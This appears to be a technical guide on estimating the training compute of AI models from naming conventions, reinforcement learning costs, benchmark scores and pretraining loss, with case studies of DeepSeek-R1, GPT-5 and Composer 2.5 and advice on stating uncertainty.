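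The choice of method also affects what an outsider can infer about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was cheaper to use than Opus and so was probably smaller and more overtrained. If Anthropic used the first method and its algorithms had not become less efficient, Sonnet took less than four times the FLOP of Opus, or less than 6.4 × 10^25 if Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 for Opus is right. The second method sets no such limit, because overtraining could have raised physical compute by more than it raised performance. Epoch AI's figures for the two models can't settle the question, since it inferred both from benchmark scores.

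### What a GPT number means

Many people read OpenAI's model numbers as a relative claim, with each whole number meaning a hundredfold increase in compute. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's staff described a convention of "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment" when discussing GPT-4.5's training. Epoch AI also puts the historical increase at around 100 times per generation. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was somewhat smaller, at about 67 times based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute.

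Half a version number should then mean a tenfold increase in compute, and GPT-4.5 roughly fits. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, as writing that the model "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". Multiplying the GPT-4 estimate by ten gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the middle hardware estimate of 2.4 × 10^26.

Repeated mentions of "10x" for GPT-4.5 may not be independent evidence. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* based its "possibly 10x more" on OpenAI's general remark that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. Karpathy may have had inside information or relied on the naming convention. That convention was looser than it sounds if OpenAI first meant to call this model GPT-5, as former employees said.

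The convention that each new GPT number means 100 times more training compute fails for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A hundred times GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would need about 800,000 H100s for months, and he estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's database lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times GPT-4 and less than GPT-4.5. An estimate based on the name would have been more than 30 times too high, so the "6" in GPT-6 is no evidence of its training compute either.

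### When to rely on a ratio

A ratio should override other evidence when the developer states it about a finished run, says which stage it covers, and compares the run with a model whose compute is public. If Meta announced that pretraining a new model had taken twice the FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, the resulting figure of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be better than any estimate from chips, cost or benchmark scores. Musk's post about Grok 3 meets every condition except the last, because Grok 2's compute is uncertain. His ratio should still override a benchmark estimate, but it should get no more weight than a hardware estimate.

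Less specific claims can still set a bound. "More than ten times" gives a minimum if the baseline is clear. A planned figure is better treated as a rough maximum, because chips often arrive late or don't all work. A ratio of cluster sizes limits the ratio of compute only if the runs were about equally long and used their chips about equally well. If a claim implies more computation than the developer's chips could have done in the time available, the estimate should use the hardware limit instead.

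## Estimating the compute of reinforcement learning and other post-training

When pretraining took nearly all the compute, an estimate based on parameters and pretraining tokens was close to the total. Around September 2024, developers learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), tripling post-training compute at that point improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at a small fraction of the cost. Leaving out post-training can now make an estimate several times too low.

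### The cost of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The compute is:

2 × N × tokens generated + 6 × N × tokens trained on + 2 × G × tokens graded

N is the number of active parameters in the model being trained, and G is the number in the grading model. Generating or grading a token takes only a forward pass, so it uses 2 FLOP per parameter instead of the 6 used in training. If the developer trains once on every generated token and grades with a simple program, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

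Developers often discard some attempts before training. An attempt's score is informative only when compared with the scores of other attempts at the same problem, so if all 16 attempts succeed, the model has nothing to learn from them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a training recipe that drops such groups. A discarded token takes 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 8. Some developers train on the same attempts several times, and each extra pass adds 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

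Checking a final answer or running code takes almost no compute, but a grading model has to read the whole attempt. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters using both kinds of grading. In the best runs with rule-based grading, updating the model took 72% of the compute. With a 7-billion-parameter grading model, that share fell to 44% because grading used part of the compute. These exact shares don't carry over to other models, since Wilhelm and Kao trained only small add-on modules. By the formula, a grader of that size would add 58% to the compute needed to fully train a 3-billion-parameter model. A grader as large as the model being trained would add 25%.

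The estimate for long attempts should also include the attention term from the 6ND calculation. Models that use tools also process search results and program output, and each token of this input adds 2 FLOP per parameter.

The compute for fine-tuning on examples follows the 6ND rule and is usually negligible. DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on about 800,000 examples, going through them twice. At 8,000 tokens each, that is 12.8 billion tokens and 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the compute for pretraining.

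### A worked example

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning then takes 10,000 steps, each with 1,000 problems, 32 attempts per problem and 10,000 tokens per attempt:

10,000 × 1,000 × 32 × 10,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 tokens

A grading model with 30 billion active parameters reads every attempt, and the developer trains on half of the attempts. The last column assumes 5% utilization for generation and 30% for everything else.

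| Work | Tokens | FLOP per token | Compute | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 3.2 trillion | 2 × 10^11 | 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 million |
| Grading them | 3.2 trillion | 6 × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.2 million |
| Training on half of them | 1.6 trillion | 6 × 10^11 | 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.9 million |
| All reinforcement learning | | | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.7 million |
| Pretraining | 12 trillion | 6 × 10^11 | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.7 million |

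Reinforcement learning accounts for 20% of the FLOP but 41% of the chip-hours.

### Why a share of chip-hours is misleading

Low utilization greatly affects estimates that start from chip-hours or cost, though it doesn't change the number of FLOP that training requires. Generation uses chips inefficiently because they spend much of their time reading parameters from memory. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5–20% in their article's main text and 1–10% in its appendix, compared with 15–35% for pretraining.

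Measurements from Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, support the lower range. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the last stages of training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, mostly reinforcement learning, took 96,561 H100-hours. The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, which at 8 FLOP per parameter per token is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.4% of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. Counting attention and discarded attempts would raise the figure somewhat. The chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to finish generating.

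These post-training stages took 8% of the chip-hours for the final model. But they account for only about 0.3% of the FLOP if the earlier stages ran at 40% utilization. An outsider who assumed they also used 8% of the FLOP would overestimate their compute by a factor of nearly 30.

The same problem affects xAI's claim that Grok 4's reinforcement learning was "at pretraining scale". If xAI meant equal chip time, and utilization was 5% for reinforcement learning and 30% for pretraining, then reinforcement learning used only a sixth as many FLOP as pretraining. With 3 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26, compared with 6 × 10^26 if xAI meant equal FLOP.

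### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying what its reinforcement learning had cost. Epoch AI soon estimated the compute for R1-Zero, an intermediate model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's charts implied about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt. Its paper didn't give the number of problems per step or attempts per problem, so Epoch AI took 1,024 and 64 from the company's earlier work:

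8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 8 = 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI's own figure is 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It is based on an unusual breakdown of 8 FLOP per parameter, with 4 for generation and 4 for training. Epoch allowed 4 for generation because V3's attention takes about as much computation as its parameters at this length. It counted only the backward pass for training because it assumed that training could reuse the forward pass from generation.

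Epoch AI estimated that this cost about $1 million, assuming the chips were used as efficiently as in pretraining. R1 itself needed a second round of reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3 because each step could have used half as many problems.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published the actual cost of training R1 in *Nature*. CTV News reported the figure as $294,000. That was on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the chip time as 147,000 H800-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million for V3. R1-Zero accounted for about 100,000 of the 147,000 hours, according to Khatri and colleagues.

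Epoch AI's cost estimate was therefore 3.4 times too high, and its compute estimate was 17 to 170 times too high. Even at their full 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 100,000 hours. At 1–10% utilization, they performed 3.6 × 10^21 to 3.6 × 10^22. The cost estimate was closer because Epoch AI also assumed too high a utilization, which partly offset the overestimate of compute.

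The error probably comes from the assumed number of attempts per step (the batch size). The other inputs came from DeepSeek's charts or the published model, so they can't have caused such a large error. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 attempts per step, while the chip-hours imply roughly 400 to 4,000. Epoch AI identified the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty, but the only alternative it considered was half as large.

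Epoch AI made two plausibility checks, but neither could have exposed the mistake. It priced the generated tokens at DeepSeek's API rates and got $0.6–2.2 million, but that calculation used the same inflated token count. It also calculated that generation would take seven to eight days, which is probably right, since 100,000 chip-hours on the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1 comes to about eight days. But the chips generate many attempts at once, so the duration is weak evidence of how many there were.

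The error spread to later work. Epoch AI's article on compute-based AI policies put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at one-fifth of pretraining compute, and Erben and colleagues gave a share of roughly 20% for R1's post-training. Both figures are too high, because at 1–10% utilization, all of R1's post-training added less than 2% to V3's FLOP.

The disclosure is also easy to misread. Reports that R1 took 80 hours on 512 chips cover only about 41,000 chip-hours, or 28% of the post-training total.

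### GPT-5

Outsiders don't know how large GPT-5's base model is or how much reinforcement learning OpenAI applied to it, so Epoch AI's estimate combines a guess about each.

1. **The base model.** Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used a smaller model than GPT-4.5. The prices fit this view. At launch, GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 had cost $150.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** Epoch AI put this at 10% to 200% of pretraining compute.
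3. **The total.** The median estimate is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 6 × 10^25 in Epoch AI's database.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range for reinforcement learning compute is 45% of pretraining compute. That would split the total into about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use that much pretraining compute if it were trained on 58 trillion tokens, which is plausible for 2025.

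Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. It argues that OpenAI could get better results by doing more post-training on a smaller model, and that competition left too little time to do the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5. Larger models make each experiment slower and more expensive, and OpenAI may also have lacked enough suitable training problems.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the uncertain share of reinforcement learning. With 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, even if reinforcement learning took twice as much compute as pretraining, the total would be about 10^26 FLOP, which is below the 1.3 to 4.3 × 10^26 implied by the cluster behind GPT-4.5. To reach the middle of that range, reinforcement learning would have to take about six times as much compute as pretraining. The gap is much smaller if GPT-4.5 took only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the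 figure inferred from its benchmark scores.

A more serious objection is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which base model it used for GPT-5. If OpenAI had built GPT-5 on GPT-4.5, the older model's pretraining would count towards the total, and GPT-5 would almost certainly have taken more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's low price makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Its speed doesn't rule it out either, because newer racks of 72 chips can serve very large models quickly. The base models of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models are also uncertain. Epoch AI considers GPT-4o the probable, but not certain, base for o1.

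A fairly small base model could also have taken a lot of compute. Nesov considered a heavily overtrained model with 260 billion active parameters unlikely, but pretraining alone would take 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP for such a model, about twice the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right, but the figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP should have an uncertainty of at least a factor of three.

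### Evidence from 2026

The best measurements are for Olmo 3, but its developer is a research institute with far less compute than the leading companies. Kourabi and Patel (January 2026) described the leading labs as "laser focused on scaling compute for RL" but didn't say what share of compute goes to RL. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, a figure that includes post-training but doesn't separate it from pretraining.

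The highest figures come from Cursor, a programming software company that built its model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor, in its launch graphic, attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to its own additional training and reinforcement learning. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives the same share. For the earlier Composer 1.5, Digital Applied reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model.

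If the 85% refers to FLOP, Kimi K2.5's 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP is the other 15%, and Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Counting only the base model would then underestimate the total by a factor of almost seven and wrongly place Composer 2.5 below the EU threshold. If the 85% refers to chip-hours and utilization was a sixth as high as in pretraining, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

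Cursor's 85% share is a poor guide to other companies. Cursor started from a base model that another developer had trained with fairly little compute, and spent its own compute on improving it. The 85% also covers more than reinforcement learning and may include experiments. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that 91–93% of the reinforcement learning compute went to development rather than the final runs.

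*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that, in small models, the most efficient share of total compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. The largest commercial models are hundreds of times bigger, so this suggests that their most efficient share is higher, but not by how much.

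Past growth rates are also a poor guide to reinforcement learning compute. In 2025, that compute was growing tenfold every few months, but Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within about a year, once reinforcement learning made up much of total training compute. Extending the 2025 trend to late 2026 would give implausibly large estimates.

### Reporting a total when the share is unknown

The simplest approach is to estimate pretraining first and then multiply:

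training compute = pretraining compute × (1 + r)

Here r is the ratio of post-training FLOP to pretraining FLOP. The ranges below are judgements based on the cases above.

| Type of model | Reasonable range for r | Multiply pretraining by |
|---|---|---|
| Released before reasoning training became common | 0.01–0.1 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Open reasoning model from 2025 with limited reinforcement learning | 0–0.1 | 1.0–1.1 |
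| Reasoning model from a leading developer, 2025 or 2026 | 0.1–2 | 1.1–3 |
| Specialised model built on another company's base | 0.1–6 | 1.1–7 |

For a leading developer's model, the central estimate of the multiplier is about 1.8, accurate to within a factor of 1.7. Although the range for r is wide, it adds fairly little uncertainty to the total. If the pretraining estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3 and the two errors are independent, the total is accurate to within a factor of about 3.4.

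It helps to report pretraining compute and total compute separately, along with the assumed range for r. In the worked example, an outsider who knew only the pretraining compute would report 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and about 1.3 × 10^25 in total, with a range of 7.9 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 for the total. When a legal threshold falls inside the range, it also helps to give the value of r at which the model would cross it. The example model reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP if post-training takes 39% as much compute as pretraining.

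The multiplier applies only to estimates that exclude post-training. If a reported cost or number of chip-hours already includes post-training, using the multiplier would count post-training twice. In that case, it is better to divide the chip-hours between the stages and apply a lower utilization to reinforcement learning.

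## Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When outsiders know nothing useful about a model's size, data, hardware or cost, they can still impute its training compute from its benchmark scores. This is the least reliable kind of estimate, because a developer with better methods can reach the same score with far less compute.

### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI works in five steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for many models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4.
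2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute. The curve is nearly flat where the test is too hard for the models, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again close to full marks.
3. For the closed model, find the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score.
4. Leave out some of the scores and check that the estimates are still reasonable.
5. Combine the result with whatever is known about the developer's computing resources.

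The curve has two fitted constants, a and b, and C is training compute:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

Solving for compute gives the formula for the third step:

log₁₀ C = (ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) − a) ÷ b

The last step can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the curves imply 10^26 FLOP for a model from a startup that had 5,000 H100s. In 120 days at 40% utilization, those chips could perform only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate should come down to about that level.

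The fourth step shows how much the result depends on individual scores, but not whether the closed developer is more efficient than the developers in the reference set, which is usually the larger source of error.

For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models that were about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. Older models needed more compute for the same score, so including them would have made the estimates too high. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while Google's Gemma 2 27B got 35% a year later with a tenth of the compute. The restriction leaves fewer models for fitting the curves, and the estimates will still be too high if the closed developer's models are much more efficient than Llama 3.

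### How errors in scores grow

According to Epoch AI, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Anything that moves a score by 6 points therefore changes the compute estimate by a factor of 10^(6/12), or about 3. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points for most models' scores, and an error of 3 points changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

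Compute estimates based on a single benchmark can be badly wrong, as models with independent estimates show. The estimates in the third column start from Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51% with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points.

| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Compute implied by the score | Epoch AI's figure from other evidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
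| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 17 times too low |
| Mistral Large | 34% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8 times too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35% | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 times too low |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 42% | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 7 times too high |

The estimates for the two oldest models are far too low, and the estimate for an unusually efficient model is far too high. Epoch AI's full procedure is more accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, because it uses many benchmarks and a more uniform reference set.

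Scores can also rise without a matching increase in compute. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% in its February 2024 version and 58% in its September version. Estimating compute from these scores would imply a twelvefold increase, which is hard to believe for an update under the same name. Distillation causes a similar problem. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Flash's scores partly reflect Pro's training compute.

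**Saturation.** Benchmarks tend to stop distinguishing between models within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, because the best models get nearly everything right. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. On that curve, a two-point error in the score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.3 at a score of 50%, but by a factor of 3 to 5 at 95%.

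**Contamination.** Test questions sometimes end up in the training data, so a model may have seen the answers. If 10% of the questions on GPQA Diamond leaked and the model got all of those right instead of half, its score would rise by 5 points and the compute estimate would rise by a factor of 2.6. Developers can also raise a score by training for the skills a popular benchmark tests, without seeing its questions.

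Reasoning models score higher than models that answer immediately, even when both took the same compute to train. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on a combined index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A curve fitted to models without reasoning will therefore greatly overestimate a reasoning model's training compute. Fitting a separate curve is difficult because developers have published compute figures for few leading reasoning models.

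### The developer's efficiency

The procedure assumes that the closed developer gets as much capability out of each FLOP as the developers in the reference set. If it is g times as efficient, the estimate is too high by a factor of g.

Efficiency improves quickly, so the age of the reference models affects the estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, using reference models one year older than the closed model makes the estimate about six times too high. Other studies have found much slower progress, so dividing by six could overcorrect.

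Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain shared by all developers between two periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

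| Yearly gain in efficiency | Correction for reference models 6 months older | 1 year older | 2 years older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Patel and Han) | Divide by 1.4 | Divide by 1.9 | Divide by 3.6 |
| 3.5 (Mertens and colleagues) | Divide by 1.9 | Divide by 3.5 | Divide by 12 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | Divide by 2.4 | Divide by 6 | Divide by 36 |

If a year-old reference set implies 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the corrected estimate is between 10^25 (the EU threshold) and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

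These studies measure slightly different things. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and some improvements may only help much larger models. They also left out post-training and everything that companies keep secret, so their rate is probably too low for a leading developer. Ho and colleagues' data include reasoning models, so their rate may attribute to training some gains that came from longer answers. The starting point also affects the estimated rate. If a developer uses a huge amount of compute to train a mediocre model, later models will match it with far less, and progress will look faster than it was. For a leading developer's model, a correction factor between three and six per year seems reasonable.

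Developers also differ in how efficiently they turn compute into benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 non-reasoning models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They used a regression to attribute differences in MMLU-Pro scores to training compute, release period, developer, and a residual for each model. They report developers' efficiency relative to a group of small developers.

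- Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as the small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times.
- Models from the same developer varied widely even after the adjustment for release period. Those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.
- On a mathematics benchmark, that gap within developers grew to 186-fold.

Because of the 41-fold gap, someone who knows a developer's usual efficiency and has one MMLU-Pro score can estimate a model's training compute only to within a factor of about 6, with 80% confidence. The usual efficiency of the most secretive companies is also very uncertain. The regression estimates Anthropic's at 8.7 times that of the small developers, but the range within one standard error is 1.3 to 60 times.

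Mertens and colleagues also concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which would make scores a fairly good guide to the compute of the best models. This conclusion depends on doubtful inputs. For GPT-4.5 they used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 17 times the middle hardware estimate. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model, and they gave it 10^25.8 FLOP. That matches the result of applying the 6ND rule to all 671 billion of the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. The correct figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, the earlier model in their comparison. On their curve, four times the compute would raise Llama 2's score from 30% to about 41%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than compute. The same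 mistake probably explains DeepSeek's low efficiency figure.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes the opposite view. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosures. He has access to the real compute figures, and his view fits Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. The two claims cover different periods, since the MIT study ends in March 2025, and the study also excludes reasoning models. Kaplan's view is the safer assumption for recent models, which are the ones people now want to estimate.

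### Combined capability indices

Ho and colleagues' method combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and the slope describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitted values allow comparisons even between models that have no benchmarks in common. The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index.

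An index solves some of the problems with single benchmarks. Hard tests can still distinguish between models that saturate the easy ones, and a leaked test distorts the score less when it is one of many. The errors are also fairly small. Epoch AI gives o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025, a score of 147 with a 90% interval from 145 to 149.

The index still reduces a model's abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also warns that developers optimise their models for benchmarks, which inflates scores.

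More importantly, the index contains no information about compute. Converting it to FLOP takes another fitted curve, with the same assumption about efficiency as before. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. GPT-4.5 took about 11 times as much compute as GPT-4, going by the middle hardware estimate. Anthropic's October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score from 1.81 to 1.97, which at the same rate would mean more than twice the compute. An index therefore measures capability more precisely, but it doesn't make inferring compute from capability any more reliable.

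### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and better predictions give a lower loss. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

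In principle, loss should be a better guide to pretraining compute than benchmark scores, because it falls smoothly as compute rises, and reinforcement learning and long reasoning don't affect it. Outsiders had no loss figures for closed models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's losses.

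The table lists some of these losses, as 机器之心 reports them, alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. That version includes many of Anthropic's own benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
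| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the October 2024 update) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI measured loss on held-out data from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), while Anthropic used its own data and units. Claude's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but Claude doesn't necessarily predict text better. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026). An outsider therefore can't estimate a Claude model's compute by looking up the compute of an OpenAI model with the same loss.

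Comparisons within one company are more useful. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a capability score 12 points lower. An estimate from capability would therefore give o3 more compute. The losses suggest that GPT-4.5 had the larger pretraining run, which is consistent with the hardware evidence. Equal losses can also show which models probably share a base. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which supports Epoch AI's view that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. The three Claude Sonnets may share a base too, in which case their pretraining compute is the same and the 10-point rise in capability came from post-training.

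Loss also provides some evidence about GPT-5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 used newer methods but still didn't match GPT-4.5's loss, so its pretraining probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's. That fits Epoch AI's conclusion about the original GPT-5.

Converting a loss into a number of FLOP is much harder, even within one company. No model can predict text perfectly, so part of the loss can never go away, and nobody knows how large that part is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Suppose the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. Going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-4.5's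 then takes 2.7 times the compute if the floor is 0.7, but 1.4 times if it is 0.3.

Better algorithms and data also lower the loss, so efficiency gains still confound compute estimates. GPT-5.5, from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. If efficiency had improved sixfold between the two models, GPT-5.5's pretraining would have needed only a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5's. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's losses have fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Attributing that acceleration to compute alone would imply an implausible jump in the size of training runs.

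There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 20% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 25% higher loss per token, because each token carries more information. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

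### Circular use of imputed figures

Using imputed figures to study how compute affects scores is circular, and it can hide real gains in efficiency.

Suppose a developer is six times as efficient as the reference set and trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. The model's scores match those of a reference model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so its imputed compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On a chart of scores against compute, this figure puts the model exactly on the reference set's curve, and a researcher looking for efficiency gains would miss the sixfold gain. Adding more models with imputed compute would make the relationship between compute and scores look tighter than it is.

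Epoch AI's imputed training compute for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues used a figure about 60 times higher and concluded that the model was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. With the imputed value, it would have looked about average, but only because the imputation method assumes average efficiency.

Researchers can exclude the values that Epoch AI labels as imputed, but figures copied elsewhere usually lose the label. Some estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, are only partly imputed. Researchers should exclude these too, or replace them with the hardware estimate alone.

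### When the method is worth using

Imputation works best for a non-reasoning model whose developer has no obvious efficiency advantage, when there are several unsaturated benchmarks and reference models from about the same date. Many closed models from 2024 meet these conditions. Imputation can also help when a small company has published only test results and the alternative is a guess.

Inferring compute from benchmark scores is a poor choice for the leading models of 2026. Nearly all of them are reasoning models, their developers have had two more years to improve their methods, and few models are suitable for comparison. Epoch AI's staff have noted how little compute data exists for recent closed models. The best-documented recent models are open ones, whose developers may be more or less efficient than those of the closed models.

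The intervals below are judgements based on the errors above. The correction in the second row is midway between yearly gains of 1.9 and 6.

| Evidence | Reasonable 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Several benchmarks, no reasoning, reference models of the same date | Within a factor of 5 |
| The same, but with reference models a year older | Divide by about 3.4, then within a factor of 6 |
| One unsaturated benchmark, with the developer's usual efficiency known | Within a factor of 10 |
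| Reasoning model, compared with other reasoning models | Within a factor of 10 or more |
| Reasoning model, compared with ordinary models | No useful estimate |

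## Combining estimates and stating the uncertainty

When two or more methods produce estimates for the same model, combining the estimates can narrow the range, but only if the methods don't have sources of error in common.

### Averaging on a log scale

Estimators state errors as factors because nearly every formula for training compute multiplies uncertain inputs. An estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP within a factor of 3 has a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26. Stating the error as plus or minus 1.2 × 10^26 would give the same upper end but put the lower end below zero.

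Averages should treat errors as factors too. To average two estimates on a log scale, multiply them and take the square root. For 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP:

√((2 × 10^25) × (6 × 10^25)) = 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

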